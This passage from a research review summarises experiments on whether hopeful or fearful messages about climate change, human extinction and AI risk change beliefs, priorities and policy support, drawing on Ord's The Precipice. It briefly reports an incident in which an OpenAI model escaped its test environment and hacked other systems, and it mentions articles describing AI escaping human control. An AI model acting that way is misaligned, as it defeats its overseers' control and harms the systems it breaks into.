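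The tournament can't settle this either, because its doom text described terrors that were possible rather than nearly certain, so it may have aroused more fear than dread. To separate the two, researchers could describe the same disaster to two groups and tell only one of them that nothing could prevent it.

### Letters from the future

Writing to a future child had increased policy support, so other researchers tried letters from the future. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under. One group read a factual report about two possible versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. A second group read about the same futures in AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living in 2050. The third group's letters were in the voice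 of the parent's own child, with the child's name and a suitable avatar.

The analysis covered 1,654 parents who read about both futures. The letters made them feel more for people living in 2050, but had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the parent's own child did no better than letters from a stranger.

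The experiment could have missed a small effect. The tournament's gain of 2.6 points out of 100 equals about 0.16 on the seven-point scale that Powdthavee and colleagues used. Their 95% interval ran from −0.20 to 0.18 for the stranger's letters and from −0.25 to 0.14 for the child's. They also set a harder test, because their control group read about climate change, while the tournament's read about Victorian England. In the control group, 659 parents met the reading requirement, but only 480 did in the group with letters from their own child. The parents who kept reading the letters may have differed from those who gave up.

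Another difference is that parents in this experiment read a letter about the future, while the tournament's participants wrote one about what they personally had done and would do. Writing the letter may work by getting people to commit themselves, which would be consistent with the evidence on active hope.

The letters made the good future more appealing and the bad one more unpleasant, but they made the good one seem less likely, by 0.42 points out of seven for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues found this drop in an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, a vivid description of a wonderful future could make people want it more but expect it less. Ord may have lowered this risk by leaving his strangest expectations out of the book.

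In *Can you picture it*, Troy and colleagues (2025) also found that positive messages carry risks as well as benefits. They gave Americans descriptions of desirable and undesirable climate futures. Some readers mentally argued against the descriptions, which could weaken the effect. Responses also depended on whether people already believed that governments, or people acting together, could deal with the problem. A hopeful story about humanity may therefore work best on readers who already have some faith that humanity can deal with its problems.

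### What hope and fear each change

Researchers have also studied political action, where neither hope nor fear has a clear advantage. *Climate Communications Evoking both Negative and Positive Emotions Drive Advocacy* reports tests of 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, followed by a second experiment with 1,986. Anger, guilt, sadness and hope stood out for encouraging public action. Fear isn't among them, though many frightening messages also make people angry or sad.

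In *be Worried, be VERY Worried* (2018), messages with negative emotions did not change how likely people were to sign a petition. People said they preferred climate messages without emotion, but they could see emotional speakers as more rational, strong and caring. Asking a focus group which message it likes could therefore easily mislead a campaigner.

Across all these experiments, the answer depends on what the message is supposed to change:

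| Outcome | What the evidence favours | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling at risk | Fear | Moderate: good news made people feel safer than bad news did |
| Willingness to share information | Fear | Strong for a single post: the doom text had the largest effect of 11 messages |
| Belief among doubters | Hope | Weak: examples of success helped, but experiments disagree about gloomy endings |
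| Policy support among doubters | Hope, or at least not doom | Moderate: the doom text reduced support and the letter exercise increased it |
| Policy support on average | Neither | Moderate: every gain in the tournament was small |
| Campaigning and other public action | Both | Moderate: hope, anger, guilt and sadness all seemed to help |
| Donations and tedious work | Neither | Moderate: results were null, negative or inconsistent |

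Nearly all of these results come from measurements taken within minutes of the message. Only three of the 24 experiments on hope that Geiger and colleagues pooled measured engagement later. Such early measurements could underestimate the value of hope, which may do more to sustain engagement for years than to start it. They could also miss the harm that worries critics of doom, which is exhaustion from hearing bad news every day rather than the effect of one alarming page.

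Ord asks individual readers to talk about extinction in public and to choose careers that reduce the risk. Of the outcomes measured here, talking in public is most like sharing information, which the frightening text increased most. Choosing such a career takes years of effort, and no message tested here reliably got people to do even a few more minutes of dull work.

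## Does describing a good future make extinction seem worse?

Ord's case depends on the idea that extinction is far worse than a disaster people could recover from, because humanity would lose its future. The climate experiments did not test this idea. Many more people agree with it when researchers describe a very good future, but it is much less clear that they then want governments to put preventing extinction ahead of priorities such as health care.

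### Parfit's comparison

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave this idea its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two years after Schell's book. Coghlan's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* quotes the passage, in which Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asks which step is worse, from peace to 99% dead or from 99% to 100%. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

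According to Coghlan, Parfit's main reason was his belief that moral philosophy had been held back by religion and might now progress further than any other subject if people survived to work on it. Coghlan would add science, art and much else to what humanity could still achieve.

The answer depends partly on what people value and partly on what they expect to happen after a near-extinction. Suppose *N* people are alive, *F* is the value of a good future measured in present lives, and *q* is the chance that survivors recover and get that future back. For a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, the two steps are:

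step to near-extinction = 0.8*N* + (1 − *q*)*F*

step from there to extinction = 0.2*N* + *qF*

The step to extinction is worse only if (2*q* − 1)*F* is more than 0.6*N*. If recovery is certain, the future only has to be worth more than about five billion lives to meet that condition. But someone who thinks the survivors have no better than an even chance of recovering should judge the step to near-extinction worse, however much they value the future. People can therefore share Parfit's values and still give the answer he thought was wrong.

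### Five versions of the question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put the question to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because people have warm feelings about the word "peace", and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, usually more than eight in ten, then said which step was greater, the one from no catastrophe to 80% dying or the one from 80% dying to extinction. The researchers describe those who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

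They randomly gave each person one of five versions:

| Version | What the text said | Britain | United States | Part of Ord's message it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | The death toll alone |
| Zebras | The catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | None, but it shows how people judge the loss of a species when they feel less for the victims |
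| Sterilisation | People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% | The loss of future generations without the killing |
| Long-term reminder | Consider the long-term consequences; survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% | 39% | Extinction is permanent |
| Utopia | Unless everyone dies, humanity will have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way" | 77% | 67% | The chapter on flourishing, stated as fact |

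The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad. Every version differed significantly from the control except sterilisation in the American sample.

Parfit was right that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad. The zebra and sterilisation versions suggest this is partly because people think about the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80% has most of the victims that extinction would. People may also overlook the long-term consequences unless prompted. The reminder contained little that participants couldn't have worked out for themselves, yet it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In Britain it had half the effect of the utopia text. Explaining only that extinction is permanent, as Ord does when he defines existential catastrophe, may therefore achieve much of the same effect without describing a utopia.

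The pattern remains when the percentages include people who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order. As a share of everyone in each British group, the figures are 19% for the control, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the utopia text.

Oxford students responded in much the same way, with 37% of the control group finding extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77% of those who read the utopia text. The researchers also tested 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of these, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting, and 95% did with the utopia text. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may motivate people to take up the cause. Joining the field could also lead people to this judgement, since they soon come across Parfit's argument.

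### A certain utopia and a possible one

The utopia text was much more forceful than most hopeful writing. It described a world without war, crime or sadness, and said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiment, Schubert (2018) called the text a "very strong manipulation" and said a weaker one might not have convinced as many people.

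It also told participants that the survivors of a near-extinction would recover, whereas the reminder said only that they could. By the formula above, that difference alone could change someone's answer. So the gap of 27 percentage points between the two British groups doesn't measure how much the quality of the future matters. To measure that, researchers would have to promise recovery in both versions and describe a good future in only one.

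Ord calls a wonderful future possible, not certain. The participants were asked to assume such a future, but Ord has to persuade his readers of it, and many people are doubtful. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans what the world would be like if humanity survived, the average answer was 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant about as good as the present and 7 meant much better. In an earlier survey that Schubert mentioned in his talk, people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present.

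Schubert took this pessimism as fairly good news, because a belief about the future should be easier to correct than a deeply held moral conviction. But describing a good future in more detail may not correct it. In the climate experiment with AI-written letters, vivid accounts of a good 2050 made that future seem more appealing but less likely.

In principle, a possible utopia could make extinction seem nearly as bad as a certain one would. Schubert and colleagues cite Bostrom's conservative estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that future amounts to ten trillion expected lives, enough to make extinction uniquely bad if the survivors of a lesser catastrophe would probably recover. But Ord deliberately left this kind of multiplication out of his book, and readers may not find it convincing either.

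The utopia text may also have changed some people's answers without making extinction seem worse. Participants compared two steps, and the text made near-extinction look better by saying that the survivors' descendants would reach the same utopia, so 80% of humanity dying now may have seemed like a terrible setback on the way there. Asking people to rate extinction by itself would avoid this problem. When Schubert and colleagues did so in their survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future rated extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.51). But the survey didn't vary what people expected, and people who were optimistic in general also rated extinction as worse.

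A promised utopia can also calm people if they expect it to come after the disaster. About a third of Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime, according to *End of world beliefs are common*, a 2026 paper by Matthew Billet and colleagues. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and think they have a personal part to play, can tolerate global threats that distress others. In Ord's story, a catastrophe would destroy the good future instead of bringing it about, so he has good reason to keep stressing that this future depends on avoiding one.

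### Who people think can reduce the risk

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies conducted in the United States and China between July 2022 and March 2024. Of 185 Americans, 92% said there were actions that would reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. In a larger sample of 568 people, 67% agreed with the stronger claim that society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century.

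Another 251 Americans rated how much different actors could do if they wanted to, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a large extent):

| Actor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Governments | 5.8 |
| For-profit companies | 4.9 |
| Social movements | 4.0 |
| Non-profit organisations | 3.9 |
| Influential individuals | 3.9 |
| Typical citizens | 3.0 |

So people seem to accept that "humanity can choose" but doubt that they have much say in the choice. Because of the words "if they wanted", a high rating for governments doesn't mean that people expect governments to act or to cooperate with each other, and collective efficacy requires some confidence in both. A message might do more by explaining how citizens can influence governments than by repeating that the risk can be reduced.

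### Sixth out of eight

When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. The median respondent thought the world spent 2% of its income on reducing the risk and should spend 11%.

The results were different among the 251 Americans who ranked eight issues against each other. On average, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But people disagreed about extinction more than about any other issue. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.7. If equal numbers of people had put it in each of the eight places, the standard deviation would have been 2.3, so many people must have ranked it at or near the top and many others at or near the bottom.

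The wording of the question probably explains part of the contrast. People can agree that something should come first without considering what they would have to put lower, but a ranking forces them to choose. But even direct comparisons can give different results. The Americans in Schubert and colleagues' survey rated work to reduce the risk of extinction as more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education, health care and social security.

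Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction is this century and how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answers were 5% and 30% in the US, and 15% and 40% in China. This suggested that people might rank extinction higher if their threshold for top priority were lower, and two experiments were designed to lower it.

In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. The researchers expected this to make them notice how much more was at stake in human extinction. It seemed to, since the median probability required for extinction to deserve top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when they chose between spending on preventing extinction and on five other issues, on a scale from −3 to +3, their average score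 was 0.64, compared with 0.54 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, though a small effect remains possible.

The other experiment gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to calculate expected value. One exercise concerned a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Most participants learned the method, with 85% getting at least two of three practice problems right. Their priorities were almost identical to the control group's, and so was their threshold for how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it came first. But the training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more people than before thought it was too unlikely to come first.

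Coleman and colleagues conclude that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their control groups give some reason to doubt this. In January 2023 the control group leaned towards extinction prevention (+0.54), while two months later another American sample from the same recruitment website leaned towards the other issues (−0.68). The January group had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. Either the samples differed or the lead-up to the question moved people much more than the arguments did.

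Neither experiment tested Ord's approach, because neither described what humanity would lose beyond the people alive at the time. The city exercise compares two death tolls, and thinking in death tolls hides what is special about extinction. A direct test would show people the long-term reminder or the utopia text and then ask them to rank the eight issues.

The ranking may also be out of date, since it comes from March 2024. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this danger rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

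### Why the worst outcome need not come first

People can consistently think that extinction would be the worst possible outcome and still give health care a higher priority than preventing it. Similarly, a homeowner may think a fire would be far worse than a leaking roof but fix the roof first, because it is leaking now and they know how to mend it. Parfit's question is only about how bad the outcomes are, while priorities also depend on how likely the outcomes are, how much a given effort would help and what people owe to those already in need.

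One plausible explanation is that people doubt effort would help. Almost everyone told Coleman and colleagues that the risk could be reduced, but some may think it could be reduced only slightly or that nobody knows how. The researchers didn't ask in enough detail to find out. If such doubts are the obstacle, describing a better future would not remove them, but describing a treaty or an inspection system might.

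People may also feel that those who are suffering now have a stronger claim to help. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people judged it morally worse to do the most good in the future than to help fewer people closer to the present. They also had less trust in the person who helped future people. Someone who puts extinction above poverty may therefore worry about seeming cold. Ord partly avoids this by including harm to people alive today among his reasons for preventing extinction.

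*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, offers another explanation. In its model, the risk of extinction makes people more impatient because the future they would save for may never come. Recognising the danger therefore weakens the incentive to prevent it. This is a theoretical result, not an observation of how people behave, but it suggests that a hopeful forecast could help, because people who expect the future to arrive have more reason to invest in it.

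### How far ahead people care

Ord's best futures begin only after the long reflection, and some people's concern for future generations might not extend that far. Law and colleagues asked Americans how many future generations, of 25 years each, society should consider when making decisions. Most respondents cared less about people the further away they live in time, and on average they answered nine generations, or 225 years. A smaller group, who cared equally about all future people, answered 19 on average. In separate tests, concern fell almost to zero after about 50 generations, or 1,250 years, which is a tiny part of the time Ord hopes humanity will last.

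These horizons also change easily. *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026) reports an average answer of 17 generations to nearly the same question. This later survey capped answers at 50 generations, which may have made large numbers seem more reasonable.

That survey's main finding was that people underestimate how much others care about future generations. On average, respondents felt at least some moral concern for the next 28 generations, but a separate sample guessed that the average American's concern stopped at 21. People also underestimated how many generations others wanted governments to consider. Law and colleagues think that correcting the mistake could encourage collective action, because people are more willing to join a cause they believe is popular, but they did not test this.

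Appeals to duty can also increase concern for future people without describing a utopia. In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked people to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a forest path where a child might later cut herself, then told them that it makes no difference whether the injury happens in a week or a century. Other participants wrote a speech as the head of a committee for future generations. Both exercises increased moral concern for people living 100 to 100,000 years from now by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The speech-writing result may be a little too high, because more people seem to have dropped out of that group.

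Law and colleagues then asked people to divide 100 points of concern among different groups. Future generations still gained, though the effects were slightly smaller. Family, friends and acquaintances fell from 66 points to between 61 and 63. The trade-off was milder than in Coleman and colleagues' ranking, and here an appeal did shift people's choices. But the points were imaginary, so participants may be less generous with money or votes.

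Donations have been harder to change. *Responsibility to future generations* tested five exercises. All five made people feel more responsible for future generations, but only writing a letter to the future increased donations to a charity.

Giving future people a representative may affect decisions more than asking everyone to care more. *The impact of imaginary future generations* describes a game in which each group of three stood for a different generation and chose between a selfish option and a sustainable one, with real money at stake. The sustainable option was the choice of 28% of ordinary groups and 60% of groups in which one member spoke for future generations. That supports Ord's suggestion of reserving seats in a legislature for such representatives, although they would also face lobbyists and elections, which the game did not include.

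## Experiments on AI risk messages

Ord puts the existential risk from artificial intelligence this century at one in ten, more than half of his total. Researchers have tested messages about this risk since 2023. Frightening messages make people rate the risk higher and seem to produce more support for pausing AI development. Both frightening and hopeful messages can increase support for regulating AI, and it isn't clear which does so more. But the hopeful messages in these tests described progress on safety or the benefits of AI, not the distant future Ord describes in his last chapter.

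### Fear, hope or both

In 2023 Roniger, a master's student at Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI, and the fourth read none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could lead to catastrophe if people misused them or if they escaped human control. The fear article covered only these dangers. The hope article was more optimistic and highlighted promising efforts to reduce the dangers. The mixed article moved from fear to hope.

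The fear article raised people's estimates of the existential risk from AI the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. The share who chose 1 was a third as large among those who read the fear article as in the control group.

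Support for a six-month pause on some AI development, which campaigners had called for that spring, was also highest after the fear article. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and those who felt hopeful were less likely. Hornsey and Fielding's climate experiment similarly found that good news left people less motivated than bad news did. A pause is a drastic step, and people have less reason to want one if they think others have the problem under control.

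The results for regulation were less clear. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Average support was highest after the hope article, but the three articles did not differ significantly. Some summaries of the study credit hope with the greatest effect and omit that the differences were not significant. With about 300 people in each group, an experiment would miss a real difference of 0.16 standard deviations about half the time, so the hope article may have had a small advantage or none.

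Finally, participants said how likely they were to look for more information about AI risk, and to start a conversation about it, in the next six months. The fear and hope articles both slightly strengthened these intentions, and neither emotion had a clear advantage. Talking about extinction is one of the things Ord asks his readers to do.

The mixed article did not stand out on any of these outcomes, though it should have done best if Nabi is right that moving from fear to hope leaves people most willing to act.

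### Credibility and a remedy that works

Roniger also asked participants what they had felt while reading, how credible they found the article and how effective they thought regulation would be. More frightened readers were more likely to support regulation, even though average support was highest after the hope article. Her explanation is partly that readers found the hope article more credible than the fear article and finished it more confident that regulation would work. The fear article's lower credibility also limited how much it raised people's estimates of the risk.

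The hope article may therefore have done well on regulation more because of response efficacy than because of hope. That would fit the theories of Rogers and Witte, and Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that fear appeals work better when people are told that the recommended action works. A campaigner who wants a regulator might do better to write more about what the regulator would do, whatever the tone of the rest of the message.

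These explanations are less certain than the comparisons between articles, because Roniger assigned the articles at random but could not assign people's reactions to them. Someone who already wanted a regulator may have found the article credible for that reason.

The study also used only one article for each emotional appeal. Roniger wrote all three herself to keep them comparable, but agreed with a commenter that they certainly differed in ways other than emotion. Those other differences may explain why readers responded differently to the articles. Some of her analyses were exploratory, and she found it hard to make firm recommendations from this study alone.

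Her results are early evidence, from when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Later experiments were larger, but they mostly compared risks with benefits, or one danger with another, rather than fear with hope about the same danger.

### Risks and benefits

In May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of some 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Another 1,330 people read only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. The risks therefore included surveillance and students never learning to write, but not extinction.

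The risk article made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative on a seven-point scale, twice the size of the 0.40-point positive change from the benefit article. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and made people less confident that science solves problems without creating new ones. The benefit article increased support for developing AI further but did not reduce support for regulation.

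The last result could matter to anyone who follows Ord in describing a wonderful future. Readers who believe that AI will bring about that future may want companies to build AI sooner, which people worried about AI risk would not want. But the benefit article did not include a catastrophe that might prevent that future, so Ord's readers might react differently.

These effects may be slightly overestimated. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skim. The people who remained in the two article groups may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

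Much shorter messages have had smaller effects. In an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, 58% of people who saw no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read one positive sentence and 55% of those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with opening passages about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while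 a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result fell just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. In the first experiment, the existential headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate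 harms.

This is good evidence that one set of alarming headlines doesn't make readers forget about bias and misinformation. It is weaker evidence against the critics' broader worry, because editors with limited space and legislators with limited time could neglect present harms even if every reader remained concerned about them.

Participants in the third experiment also rated how significant each outcome would be if it happened. They gave existential risks about the same rating as immediate risks and AI's benefits. This resembles Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad unless someone draws their attention to the future it would destroy. The headlines raised people's sense of what AI might do, while Ord describes humanity's potential in order to change their judgement of how much would be lost.

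### Longer warnings

Longer texts can change more than beliefs about risk. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were human affects how people see it, and found little effect. To check that a single reading session could change people's minds at all, they gave another 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms. They analysed answers from the 97 who passed a reading test.

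Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI. Hou and colleagues analysed the changes with Bayes factors, which show how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another:

| Opinion | Result after the Doomsday packet | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | Less positive | About 147,000 in favour of a change |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | Less confident | 37 in favour of a change |
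| Whether AI will replace human workers | Little or no change | 7 in favour of no change |
| How responsible users are for harm | Little or no change | 5 in favour of no change |
| How responsible developers are for harm | Little or no change | 3 in favour of no change |
| Whether humans could lose control of AI | Inconclusive | Too close to 1 to favour either |

The drop in confidence about testing should concern campaigners, because testing is one of the main remedies they propose. A text that makes people more worried about AI may also make them doubt what could be done about it. In Witte's terms, threat would rise while efficacy fell. However, participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, always in the same order, so the change in questions could account for some of the drop. The result for society is more reliable because participants answered the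 same question both times.

The packet was closer to a fear appeal than to doom-centred messaging as this reference defines it. One excerpt called for "immediate, proactive measures", which implies that people still have time to act.

Several other studies have measured opinions before and after a warning without a comparison group. In a pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* gave all its American and Dutch participants the same assessment before and after the message. People in such studies can usually guess what the researcher hopes to find, and may answer accordingly.

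Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Each read one of four texts: an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not significantly, and the texts had similar effects. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

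Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per text, so Field could have missed small or moderate differences. Readers rated Russell's argument the most favourably, which hints that credibility matters to experts as it did to the general public in Roniger's study.

### Jobs and children before extinction

Other researchers have asked which dangers to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

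Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it slightly higher, at fourth.

Making people choose between messages reveals small preferences more clearly than letting them call every message important. But the method only compares the messages with one another, so the existential messages, though they came last, might still have made people more willing to act than no message at all. Someone who picks a message as compelling also might not sign a petition because of it. The climate research had already shown that people's preferences among messages do not reliably predict how those messages affect them.

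Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could noticeably affect its score. Mental health scored badly largely because people disliked one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. Better writing might also have improved the score for existential risk, though probably not enough to overtake jobs.

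The researchers have a stake in the subject. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They share many of Ord's concerns about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the theme to fail. But they argue for a strategy built on everyday harms and explain the result partly by terror management theory, which has poor evidence behind it.

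The test by Trippenbach and colleagues suggests that extinction is a bad subject for a one-line message to the general public. Its most important limitation for Ord is that it compared only topics, so it can't show whether a hopeful line about extinction would do better than a frightening one.

In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected them with politics, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain. In the experiment behind UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2,440 Americans read about AI development, with different timelines for how soon it would advance. Shorter timelines made them slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but didn't meaningfully change their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income.

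Extinction has a similar problem, since many people who believe in the danger don't treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A message that raises belief in the risk, as the fear article and the existential headlines did, may therefore barely change people's priorities.

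### From present harms to future ones

Campaigners can use both kinds of danger by starting with one and moving to the other. The research company Engagious tried this in July and August 2026 in dial tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a four-step message. The message begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems. The third step covers the catastrophes that AI might cause in the future, and the fourth presents laws that would help prevent them, such as government testing and an emergency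 "kill switch".

In the first round, in July, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced them with an account of the incident, which most participants hadn't heard about and many found horrifying. According to Engagious, future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

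Other changes to the script could also explain the result. The August version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts or publish scores for them, so the result is more a good idea for an experiment than experimental evidence.

The groups also responded to two kinds of optimism. In the first round, people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives liked these policies better than "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. A rival script, which promised that AI would transform health, food production and the economy, did poorly, and many participants didn't believe it.

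That script argued against regulation, so it doesn't fairly represent Ord's message. But Ord also has to make an extraordinary future believable. The AI-written letters about a good 2050 had made that future seem less likely, and these groups were just as hard to convince. A concrete safeguard seems easier to believe in than a world without disease.

Stories about individuals may also help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories with statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. This finding is hard to apply to extinction, where everyone is a victim. Ord personifies humanity as a teenager, but it is still harder for readers to picture humanity suffering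 than one child.

### The evidence by outcome

The experiments on AI messages support these judgements about each outcome:

| Outcome | What the evidence favours | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe | Fear | Fairly strong: the fear article and the existential headlines both raised it |
| Worrying about present harms | Neither | Fairly strong: existential headlines didn't consistently raise or lower it |
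| Supporting a regulator | Fear or hope | Moderate that a warning helps; weak that hope helps more |
| Supporting a pause | Fear | Weak to moderate: one experiment, with one article of each kind |
| Intending to learn and talk more | Fear or hope | Weak: small effects on what people said they would do |
| Believing that safeguards work | Hope about specific remedies | Weak: the hope article's advantage may have other causes, and the Doomsday packet had no control group |
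| Wanting AI development to continue | Good news about AI | Moderate: benefits raised support and risks lowered it |
| Finding a short message compelling | Jobs and children, not extinction | Moderate: one large test of stated preferences |

As in the climate experiments, people gave nearly all of these answers within minutes of reading.

### An experiment on Ord's full story

None of these studies tests the combination that makes *The Precipice* distinctive: a grave danger, a way to reach safety, time to reflect, a very good future and a role for the reader. A researcher could test it by giving all participants the same account of the danger and adding the other elements one at a time.

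| Text | What readers learn | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Nothing about extinction | The starting point |
| Danger only | The main risks, with Ord's estimates | Against the unrelated text: what a warning does |
| Danger, no way out | The same, and that nothing can prevent a catastrophe | Against danger only: what hopelessness does |
| Danger and remedies | The same risks, and policies that would reduce them | Against danger only: what response efficacy does |
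| Danger and a good future | The same risks, and how well life could go | Against danger only: what the good future does |
| Danger, remedies and a good future | Both additions | Whether the two work better together |
| Full story | Both, plus the long reflection, humanity's coming of age and the reader's part | Against the previous text: what the story adds to its contents |

The texts should take about the same time to read, since impatience may explain some of the odd results in the climate tournament. Researchers could lengthen the shorter ones with neutral material about the history of the Earth. They should also ask several writers to write a version of each text, so that one good or bad piece of writing doesn't decide the result. They should then repeat the experiment with engineered pandemics in place of AI. Participants who read that nothing can be done would need to be told afterwards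 that this claim was invented for the experiment.

Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. Seven groups of that size would take about 11,000 people, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, and would cost roughly $180,000 at the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid each reader. Testing whether remedies and a good future reinforce each other would take about twice as many people in each of the four groups involved, for an effect of the same size.

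Researchers would also have to measure separately several things that are easy to confuse. For example, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote stories with an AI system about how an unfamiliar risk might affect their own lives. One control group read an expert's story about a similar subject, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. These two groups let the researchers separate the effect of the personal story from the effects of information and of the writing itself.

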